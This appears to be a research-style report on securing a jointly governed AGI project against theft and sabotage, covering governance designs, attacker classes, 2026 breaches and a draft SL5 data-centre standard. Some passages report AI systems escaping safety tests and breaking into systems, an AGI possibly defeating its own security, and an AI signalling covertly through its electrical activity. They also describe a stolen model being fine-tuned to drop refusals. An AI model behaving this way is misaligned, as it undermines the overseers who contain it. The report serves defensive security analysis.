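# Security and Information Risks of an AGI Governed by Many Countries

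## What is a globally governed AGI, and what would have to be protected?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. Many countries would build, own and control a globally governed AGI through a common organisation, which this report calls the joint project. Each country with a formal share in that control would be a member, and a member with the project's data centres or staff on its territory would be a host country. No government has announced such a project. Since 2023, researchers have published a handful of designs for one, most of which assume that other states would try to steal or sabotage the system.

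### Weights, secrets and three kinds of loss

An AI model starts as a very long list of random numbers. During training, thousands of specialised chips use these numbers to process data, measure how far the result is from the desired one, and adjust the numbers slightly. They repeat this for weeks or months. The final numbers are called the model weights, and they are stored in ordinary files. Using the finished model is called inference. A user sends a question, and chips loaded with the weights compute an answer.

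*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) projected that the leading training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, but warned that the method behind such figures is shaky. A thief could avoid that expense by copying the weights, which costs almost nothing, and would then need only enough chips to run the model.

A globally governed AGI project would also have to protect its algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that would let someone else build a comparable model. Abecassis and colleagues point out that leading AI companies tend to keep such methods as trade secrets rather than patent them, because they do not want to reveal crucial technical information. Someone who learned these methods would still have to pay for a training run. However, an engineer can remember a method and take it elsewhere without copying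 any files, which is not possible with model weights.

Security specialists usually sort what can go wrong into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something. A joint project would lose it if one member's intelligence service stole a copy of the weights. Integrity means that nobody has secretly altered the system. An engineer would break it by slipping material into the training data so that the finished model favoured his own government, even if nothing was stolen. Availability means that the system works when its rightful users need it. A host country could end that by cutting the power to a data centre during a trade dispute. Protecting one of these can weaken another. For example, keeping spare copies of the weights in several countries would stop any single host from switching the project off, but it would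 also give thieves more copies to target.

### The main designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most closed design, a single facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would forbid all other training runs above a fixed size, with a suggested limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps used to measure a training run). The facility would preferably be in a neutral place such as Singapore, and its sensitive systems would have no connection to outside networks. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and sign secrecy agreements with prison as the penalty for breach. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on the same plan, adds security clearances and regular vulnerability testing.

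Hausenloy and colleagues concede that including more countries may directly weaken security. They propose letting many countries join the ban on outside training while only a few take part in the most advanced research, and vetting results before sharing them, even with researchers from signatory countries. Under this arrangement, most members would have to trust work they could not see.

"CERN for AI" is a looser label for a civilian laboratory that member states fund and run together, as they do the CERN particle-physics centre near Geneva. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that such a laboratory could keep its secrets, because its staff would come from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection. He argues that CERN offers no lesson here because fundamental physics requires little secrecy. He thinks a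 United Nations project would find it even harder to keep secrets, since its researchers and managers might come from nearly 200 countries.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a much narrower membership of the United States, its allies and private companies. He ranks a purely national project as the most secure, an allied one second and a corporate one last. The ranking is a judgement based on general considerations (states can impose stricter vetting than firms, and allies add ways in for spies), not on measurements. Belfield would keep the allied project's computing clusters inside the United States and have the American national security community run their physical, cyber and personnel security. This is a sensible way to guard against theft by outsiders, but it doesn't protect the allies against the United States itself, which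 Belfield expects to notify or consult them rather than give them a vote.

In a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues propose a joint project for countries outside the two leading AI powers. They call these countries bridge powers, meaning those with real AI talent and infrastructure but too little to keep up alone. By their count, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Members would pool chips, researchers and data in a few core facilities and could share research findings regularly. The stated goal is to build frontier models, meaning models at or near the state of the art, and AGI is not named as the goal.

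The memo also warns about renting computing power abroad. A foreign provider could leave data and algorithms without security guarantees (confidentiality), plant vulnerabilities or manipulate the model's behaviour (integrity), and cut off access if relations soured (availability). The warning is meant for non-members, but it also applies within the partnership, because a core facility in one member country is on foreign soil for all the others.

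Bostrom himself prefers open global investment, which does not require a joint project. One or more ordinary corporations would build AGI, with shares open to buyers everywhere, including rival governments (he mentions a possible cap of 20% for any one country). Foreign states would get profits and votes at shareholder meetings, but not custody of the weights. The company and its home government would remain responsible for security, and that government could insist on vetting technical staff. This is close to how AI companies work now, and it avoids most of the difficulties of shared custody.

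It still leaves the company open to seizure by that government. To guard against this, Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries and setting up a remote shutdown arrangement. Each of a group of countries would hold a cryptographic key and periodically send a signed message, and the data centres would run only while enough messages arrived. No single country could stop the company, but a large enough group could.

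### Intelsat for AGI

The most specific terms are in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought. He calls it closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, has no plans to take it further, and expects many of the details to be wrong. It is still useful because a reader can work out what would follow from those details.

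The name comes from Intelsat, which the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia formed in 1964 to own a global satellite communications network. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. In return for quick agreement on favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate, and from 1973 the new terms capped its share at 40%. MacAskill and Hadshar see the same bargain as a model for AGI, but grant that the stakes and the military uses are greater. Intelsat also gave its members free access to all inventions and technical data. This would transfer badly to an AGI project, because every government in it would get the project's algorithmic secrets.

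MacAskill's plan has nine founding members. Five already share intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Other governments, including China, and large companies could buy in later. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

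Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a project in which the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from attacks on members. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, but companies would have no votes. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The series presents the core of the idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day.

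Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which is six of the nine. In the draft treaty at the end of the note, these decisions include the choice of company to build the AGI, limits on the values the company may train into it, the timing of deployment, and any release of the weights. Security arrangements are not on the list, so on a plain reading the United States would decide those by itself.

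The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes, while the main text also requires a certain number of founders to agree. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need fewer than 15 percentage points from other shareholders under the draft treaty. It could get them from later investors, provided that governments had bought most of that stock, and overrule all eight other founders.

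The project would contract development to one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Members would need the project's approval for any training run outside the project above 10^27 FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Countries in good standing would get cheap, restricted access to the models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade. The arrangement is provisional, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first.

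Two safeguards bear directly on security. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the weights (scramble them so that nobody can read them without a key) and divide them among the nine founders, at least six of whom would have to act together to unlock them. MacAskill's reason for both is that the United States might otherwise take full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

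The note does not specify whether one founder could trigger a kill switch alone. If so, New Zealand could halt the project, and so could anyone who had coerced or hacked the right office in Wellington. Bostrom's scheme of signed messages avoids this by requiring a group. The lock on the weights has a different problem, because it depends on how many founders agree, while votes are weighted by equity. Six founders without the United States could open the weights, even though they could never win a vote to release them, and any four could prevent everyone else from opening them.

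MacAskill prefers this plan to a UN-led project. He thinks a UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. He lists "more actors" among the plan's drawbacks compared with a US-only project, since they could make information security harder.

### What governments have done so far

The closest thing to a first step toward a globally governed AGI is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), says the initiative will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be non-profit,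 with €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and says operations will start in the second quarter of 2027. It describes the laboratory's purpose as work on frontier models that would reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers.

This resembles the blueprint for bridge powers far more than Intelsat for AGI; the only countries it has in common with the latter are Germany and the Netherlands. Its budget is also modest compared with the $2.8 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for a single leading training run in 2027, although public computing time may stretch it. A shared laboratory for frontier research is still some way from an AGI that countries control jointly.

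Some of the governments behind EFAI had already backed closer supervision of AI companies. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including Finland, Germany and the Netherlands, joined the European Commission in calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also asked UN member states to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. Such a body would inspect systems that others build and own. Neither the United States nor China had signed when the statement came out.

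### The assets, and who might threaten them

A joint project would have to protect at least seven kinds of asset, of which the model weights are the most obvious. Several of these assets would cause harm if someone altered them, even without copying anything.

| Asset | If someone copies it | If someone alters, deletes or withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The thief can run the AGI, given enough chips | The system changes its behaviour or stops working |
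| Algorithmic secrets | A rival can train a comparable model | The project's own research goes astray |
| Training data | Members' confidential records leak | The model learns a bias that nobody approved |
| Cryptographic keys | The thief can pose as a rightful key holder | Members lose access to their own system |
| Logs of activity | Readers learn who is working on what | Intruders can hide their tracks |
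| Members' queries | One government reads another's worries and plans | The system answers a question that nobody asked |
| Outputs | Others gain the project's results, or material to train a model of their own | Members act on false advice |

The designs pay too little attention to members' queries. A finance ministry preparing a devaluation, or a navy looking for weak points in its own fleet, would reveal a lot through its questions alone. Abecassis and colleagues list this among the dangers of depending on American or Chinese systems, because those systems' home states could copy the sensitive data that users exchange with them. In a joint project, the operator of the data centre could also copy this data.

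States that have not joined, or that the members have excluded, might threaten these assets, as might criminals looking for something to sell. Members might too, since each has lawful access and may want more than its share. The host country could also be a threat because it controls the buildings, power supply and police. Other potential threats are contractors, including the AI company that trains the model and the firms that make the chips and maintain the buildings. Staff may act for money or conviction, or because a government at home is threatening their families. The AGI itself could also be a threat. The leaders who signed the September statement said that capable AI systems had recently escaped safety tests, exploited security flaws and broken into real-world systems, so an AGI might defeat the security around it without a human accomplice.

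An AI company faces most of these threats too, but everyone defending it answers to a single management. That management can decide who holds the keys, dismiss an employee it suspects and call in the police of one country. A joint project would have no such management, and its defenders might also attack one another. A German engineer reviewing the code might be protecting it from the Americans or collecting it for Berlin, and colleagues watching him work couldn't tell which. This suspicion is part of MacAskill's plan, which uses kill switches and divided weights to restrain the country that supplies half of the computing power and most of the money.

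## Who would try to steal the system, and do more members make theft easier?

A globally governed AGI would attract thieves from hobbyists to intelligence services with thousands of staff, and defences that stop a hobbyist would barely slow an intelligence service. Most discussions of the problem use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND designed the scale for AI companies, so it assumes a single owner that has to keep out strangers and catch disloyal staff.

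### Attackers and security levels

RAND grades operations by the people, time and money behind them. It defines five classes of operational capacity (OC), each able to do everything the classes below it can. Five security levels (SL) match these classes, so a system is at SL3, for example, if it can withstand an OC3 operation.

| Class | Rough size of the operation | Typical attacker | Level needed |
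|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist | SL1 |
| OC2 | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hacker after an easy target | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Criminal syndicate or disloyal insider | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Leading intelligence service on routine work | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | The same kind of service on a top-priority target | SL5 |

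AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes what an OC5 operation might look like. While hackers attacked the network, recruiters would approach employees at every rank, and a logistics team would try to plant flaws in the hardware before it arrived. Other specialists would study the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the models inside. If all of this failed, the attackers might try to force their way into the building. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told AI Frontiers that a project needs SL5 only if keeping out such operations is critical. A joint AGI project that left out a major power would almost certainly meet that condition.

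RAND collected some figures on the scale of state hacking. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, the director of the FBI has implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking. These figures come from press reports and from officials with a reason to stress the threat. They also cover all of a state's targets, and RAND notes that even the most advanced states rarely mount an operation of the highest class.

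The scale dates from 2024 and measures attackers largely by headcount, which is now a poor guide to their ability. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) could do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers. It added that groups with less experience and money could now potentially mount large attacks (Smith 2025, in *Fortune*). Ten criminals with good agents may therefore manage what took a hundred specialists in 2024. The levels still make sense because each is defined by the attacker it can withstand, but a building that met SL3 in 2024 may not meet it now.

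### Routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 ways to reach a company's model weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against organisations, though mostly to steal things other than weights. A thief would usually need to combine several.

Network intrusion begins with a flaw in software. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. An intruder might use one to take over an office laptop, then look for a way from there to servers with more privileges and eventually to the weights. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which helps defenders somewhat, because an unexplained transfer of that size is easier to notice or block than an email.

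An intruder who tricks an employee out of a password can log in as that employee and skip much of the work of breaking in. At an AI company, the targets would be staff and contractors, but a joint project would also have users in every member's ministries and armed forces. A login that only allows questions to the model is much less useful to a thief than an engineer's login, so the number of accounts matters less than what each one can do.

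Insiders already have real credentials. In March 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges against a Google engineer who, according to the indictment, moved AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. RAND's list also includes bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", in which a spy service gets its own person hired. A joint project would make candidate placement almost unnecessary, since governments would openly nominate many of the engineers. Members would expect to make these nominations, and a rule against nominating people with government ties would exclude most people with a security clearance.

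A thief can get around the project's own defenses by going through its suppliers. The thief could tamper with chips, cooling equipment or purchased software, or break into a firm that holds the project's information. The project would probably have more suppliers because members would want contracts for their own industries.

Physical attacks can involve small devices as well as raids. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the computer it is plugged into. It also lists military takeover, which is unlikely for a company in California but a central danger for a joint project, because the host country's soldiers would be near the weights.

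Strong protection against one of these routes does little against the others. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and the Iranian nuclear programme among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security.

### What a thief would gain

To run the model, someone with a copy of the weights also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND thinks a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. In 2024, RAND priced the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

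Running a single copy would take little hardware. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 15 chips could hold them. Two standard servers contain 16, and a criminal gang could rent those. But much of an AGI's value to a state would come from running it on a huge scale, as a workforce of researchers, programmers or hackers. With 10,000 chips, a thief could run about 600 copies at once, each handling many requests. China has enough chips to do far more than that, but most other states do not.

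A thief would also escape the owner's controls. The joint project could block a user who asked for help with a biological weapon, but it would not see requests made to a stolen copy. The thief could train the model further so that it no longer refused such requests. Nobody could revoke the weights once they were on someone else's computers.

How long a stolen system would stay valuable depends on how soon others could get an equally capable one. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the leading closed ones. If the gap were six months, a thief who took a new model two months after its completion would gain a four-month lead over people who waited for an open-weight equivalent. That lead would be a poor return on a billion-dollar operation unless those months were unusually important. They might be if an AGI could speed up research on its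 own successor or find weaknesses in a rival's defences before the rival could fix them.

Some designs for a joint project would keep a stolen copy valuable for much longer. Under the global monopoly that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, no free alternative would catch up, so a stolen copy could remain the official system's only rival for years. Banning other projects would leave thieves with fewer targets, but it would make the remaining one much more valuable.

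Algorithmic secrets keep their value beyond the current model, because a thief can also use them to build the next one. They are also harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the 2024 work, identifies 44 ways to obtain them and notes that some secrets could leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

### Breaches at AI companies in 2026

Three incidents in 2026 show how people get into leading AI companies. There is no public evidence that anybody obtained model weights in any of them.

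On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because it was so good at hacking. About fifty organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, received access so that they could repair their own software. By that evening a small group from a private Discord channel was also using it. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the members guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses, and an employee of an Anthropic contractor seems to have helped. They were still using the model two weeks later, when Bloomberg reported the story. Anthropic said it had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems.

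*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the group had learned about Anthropic's naming habits from an earlier theft at Mercor, a supplier of AI training data. "Leaked" here means that the group could put questions to Mythos. The weights stayed on the company's computers, and Anthropic could end the access by closing the account or changing the address. RAND's scale does not cover this kind of misuse, but it would still be serious for a joint project, because two weeks with an AGI could be long enough to plan an attack or extract useful research.

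David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the episode was "bound to happen". He said that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that every added partner made a leak more likely. Mythos is a weak example of this usual argument against a large membership, because the access came through a contractor and nothing in the reports suggests that any of the partner companies was at fault. Anthropic could have had the same leak with no partners.

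Later in the year, a start-up called Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Cathedral, whose founder had worked in the US government's DOGE cost-cutting office, was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 drew on the *Washington Post* for a detailed account, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days trying to break the company's own software and failed. It then turned to commercial products that Anthropic used for administration and sales, where it found salaries, meeting notes and internal chats about advanced models, but no weights or code for the AI systems.

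Cathedral called the breach a wake-up call for American firms, while Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the danger to national security and broken the programme's rules. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Cathedral sells security tools, so it had a reason to make the breach sound alarming, and Anthropic had an obvious reason to play it down. Either way, the chats deserve more attention than the salaries, because a company can protect its model weights well while the people who train the models discuss their methods in an ordinary office program.

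The third case also concerns conversations. On 30 September OpenAI staff found a recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in a conference room used by executives. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national, on 9 October. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, cameras had recorded him near the room about six times in September, though he had no authority to use it. A newly installed camera then filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

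The former OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and his trial will begin on 20 January 2027. Prosecutors said he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). On 24 November a judge granted him bail of $1 million, citing a lack of evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). So far, the case can't serve as an example of state espionage. Such a case would be more awkward to handle in a joint project, because the suspect's government might be a shareholder and might ask why its citizen was under suspicion.

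### Does each new member add to the risk?

The argument that more parties mean more leaks rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose that each of *n* organisations has the same chance *p* of a serious leak in a given year, and that a leak at one has no effect on the others. The chance that every organisation avoids a leak is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one leak is

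1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each organisation has a 1% chance of letting the system be stolen, the total risk is about 9% with nine organisations and about 33% with forty. Nobody has measured the real rates, so the 1% and the other rates below are only illustrations, but they help show which features of a project matter most.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one serious leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 9 members at 1% each | 9% |
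| 40 members at 1% each | 33% |
| 9 members, eight at 1% and one at 20% | 26% |
| 40 members, but only two hold anything worth stealing, at 1% each | 2% |
| 5 separate national projects at 5% each | 23% |
| 1 joint project at 5%, plus 9 members at 1% each | 13% |

A joint project could be safer than several national ones, provided it doesn't have too many members. If five countries each built their own AGI, with a 5% risk of theft apiece, a thief would have about a 23% chance of getting at least one. A joint project with nine members, each adding a 1% risk, would be much safer if the members were the only source of leaks. But its headquarters and data centres could also leak, even if every member behaved perfectly. If these carry the same 5% risk as a national project, the total risk with nine members is 13%. The joint project then remains safer until it has about 20 members, and with 40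 it would be riskier than the five national projects.

The rates would also differ between members, and a patient attacker would look for the weakest one. In the table, replacing one of nine careful members with a careless one, at 20%, raises the risk about as much as expanding from nine careful members to thirty. Admission standards could therefore matter more than the number of members.

The risks would not be independent either. If all nine members used the same login software, a single flaw in it could expose them all. In the extreme case, where they all leak together or not at all, the chance of any leak falls from 9% to 1%. But shared software also gives attackers a reason to spend more on finding the flaw, which would push up the 1%. The five national projects would also share some risks, because they would buy many of the same chips and hire from the same small group of engineers.

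Limited access makes the biggest difference. A member that can only send questions to the AGI cannot lose the weights, because it doesn't have them. It could still lose its login, as happened with Mythos, or reveal its own questions. Nevo told AI Frontiers that even inside an AI laboratory, most work does not require reading the full weights directly. If only two of forty members could reach the weights, the calculation for weight theft should count only those two. It should also include contractors, which a count of members would leave out, because both Mythos and the Cathedral intrusion involved outside firms or their products.

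A small yearly risk also adds up. If each of nine members had a 1% chance of a serious leak each year, the chance of at least one over ten years would be about 60%. MacAskill's plan could run until 2045, although any models leaked early on would be long out of date by then.

### Fuchs and Khan

Two famous thefts of nuclear technology took place inside multinational arrangements. Both involved designs and knowledge, so they resemble the theft of algorithmic secrets more than the theft of model weights.

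Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing information to the Soviet Union. In 1943 he went to the United States with a group of scientists Britain sent to help the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 he moved to its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. There he worked on the physics of the plutonium bomb, and in 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949, and Fuchs confessed the following year.

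The partnership helped him. British security officers had reports of his communist past but cleared him anyway, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance instead of investigating him thoroughly themselves. A joint project would tend to repeat this mistake, because a member can't easily send its own investigators to another country to interview an engineer's old neighbours.

However, Los Alamos would have leaked even without the British. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently told Soviet intelligence about the plutonium bomb, and David Greenglass, an American machinist, passed on sketches of some of its parts. Fuchs knew more than either of them and was probably the most valuable source. Excluding the British mission would have made the Soviet copy harder to build but would not have kept the design secret. The project would also have lost some very good physicists.

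The case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, better supports the fear that a large membership makes theft easier. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to work together on developing centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. From 1972 Khan worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of the Dutch partner in their company, Urenco. His clearance was limited, but in 1974 he spent more than two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, helping to translate secret German documents into Dutch. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers. Pakistan used these to build its enrichment programme, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

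In this case, sharing gave Khan access to the German designs. The documents were in the Netherlands because of the partnership, and they needed translating because the partners spoke different languages. West Germany had no say over whom a Dutch subcontractor hired. A purely Dutch programme might still have employed Khan, but he could then have taken only Dutch designs.

The two cases show that a partnership is weakest where one country accepts another's vetting or sends its secrets to another's contractors. They cannot be used to estimate how often secrets leak, since people remember them because they were disasters. Stolen weights would be worse in one respect, because a thief with enough chips could run a stolen AGI within days, while Pakistan needed years to turn Khan's papers into working centrifuges.

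### Could a joint project be safer than the alternatives?

Supporters of a joint project can reply that its critics compare it with a perfectly guarded national project, when the real alternative may be several competing projects run by companies. The arithmetic partly supports this, but only if the joint project replaces the others. If the five national projects in the earlier example continued, adding a joint project would raise the total yearly risk from 23% to 33%.

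Even if the joint project truly replaced five national ones, it would attract more attackers, because intelligence services that would have divided their efforts among five targets could all aim at one. With nine members, the risk at the project's own facilities would have to triple, from 5% to 15%, to erase its advantage over five national projects. That is a fair margin, but a leak would also do more damage because it would end the members' monopoly rather than weaken one competitor among five.

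A joint project could also draw on government security, which companies can seldom match. Governments can investigate applicants, share intelligence about planned attacks and post armed guards around a building. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to bring American AI systems up to the highest level. But secrets also leak from government agencies. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a vast number of files from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. Anne Neuberger, who later became the agency's chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency then began to treat trusted insiders as a real threat. It monitored staff for unusual behaviour and required two people to approve risky tasks.

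Strict vetting would also make it harder for a joint project to hire talented researchers. Background checks can take months or years, and AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. A project that excluded them would lose many of the people best able to build an AGI. If China were a member, the project could hardly exclude them.

The last part of the reply is that a country that already benefits from the AGI has less reason to steal it. Under Forethought's plan, a country caught stealing would presumably lose its cheap access and its share of the equity. This might well deter a middle-sized state that could not run the model on a large scale anyway. It would do less to deter a great power, which might value a copy it controls far more than a share in somebody else's. Deterrence also depends on whether the project can identify the thief.

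Britain had a stake in the Manhattan Project, and in 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate, even after the war. But in 1946 the US Congress passed a law that ended the exchange of atomic secrets. Britain then built its own bomb, relying heavily on what its scientists had legitimately learned at Los Alamos. Without that knowledge, its government would have been in a much weaker position. Members of a joint AGI project who remembered this would have good reason to take home as much as they could while they still had access.

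## Can a data centre be made safe from the most capable states?

A joint project would need a building that could withstand the largest operations on RAND's scale, including operations by the project's own members. The most detailed plan for one is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists. It sets out what an AI company would have to build and buy to reach SL5, the top of the scale. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA contributed, though they do not necessarily endorse the result.

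The draft is only version 0.1. It covers measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and getting new security features into chips, and leaves many ordinary controls for later versions. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft's main example is a company whose AI is close to doing AI research without people. A joint project might well reach that point too, but the governments running it could not adopt the draft's rules unchanged, because the rules rely on a single head of security.

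### The layers of the draft standard

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues assume that the attack is a billion-dollar operation in RAND's highest class. The attackers know techniques years ahead of anything public, and their state has spent decades gaining access to other countries' networks. No single barrier is likely to stop them, so Thiergart and colleagues combine several kinds.

The outermost barrier is an air gap, meaning the company's secure network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network can still join several buildings, such as a data centre and a research office, if all of them meet the same standard. Traffic between buildings would pass through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so an attacker who found a flaw in one would still have to break the other.

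Within this network, the model weights would stay in isolated areas called weight enclaves and could be used only there. Training, inference and research into the model's internal workings would all take place in these enclaves. Every program run there would first have to pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature, and the AI chips would not run unsigned code. Researchers could experiment freely elsewhere on the secure network, but without direct access to the weights.

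Even inside an enclave, the draft assumes that the ordinary computers around the AI chips may have been hacked. Data would reach a chip encrypted, and the chip would decrypt it internally and encrypt the results before any other machine could read them. The chip would also have to prove which software it was running. Current products do not meet these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a neighbouring processor for some of the protection, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks. Current chips also cannot stop an intruder from combining several approved operations, each harmless alone, to send data out. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a project that wanted them in 2029 would have to start negotiating now.

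The building would follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. It would have no windows unless safety codes required them, and only authorised people could enter, through pairs of interlocking doors. Guards would have to answer an alarm within five minutes if secret material was in the open, or 15 if it was locked away. The draft requires shielding around the rooms, and again around the racks that hold the weights, to keep spies from picking up electromagnetic emissions. The rack shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. It would also hinder an AI that tried to send messages by varying its own electrical activity, a possibility that Thiergart and colleagues take seriously.

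The company would assign staff to five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the top level could enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would always have to be present. Two people would also have to approve important operations on the weights. The company would recheck its most trusted staff every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks can catch agents of a capable state, and suggest companies may need government help.

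Suppliers would be assessed continuously, and the company would test a sample of its AI chips on arrival to check that the security features work. Training data is also a supply, so new data would be held in a separate area for automated screening, and people would review suspicious items. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening cannot reliably catch what a sophisticated attacker has planted, which makes this one of the weakest layers.

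### How a slow connection protects the weights

Unlike most of these barriers, the limit on outbound data does not depend on software working as intended or on somebody noticing an intruder. Each enclave would send data out through hardware that physically cannot exceed a certain speed, so even an intruder who controlled every computer inside could only copy the weights out slowly.

The draft does not give a figure for this limit, since it depends on the size of the model and how long the owner wants to protect it. If the weights again take up two terabytes, copying them out at one megabyte a second would take about 23 days. At 10 kilobytes a second, it would take about six years, by which time the model would be worth little.

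The same limit applies to the model's answers. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a connection of 10 kilobytes a second can send 1,000 tokens a day to each of 216,000 people. A service with a billion such users would send out four terabytes a day. This is twice the size of the weights, so a limit high enough for the service would let the weights out in 12 hours.

| Limit on outbound data | Time for 2 terabytes to leave | Users who could receive 1,000 tokens a day |
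|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6 years | 216,000 |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 8 months | 2.2 million |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 22 million |
| 46 megabytes a second | 12 hours | 1 billion |

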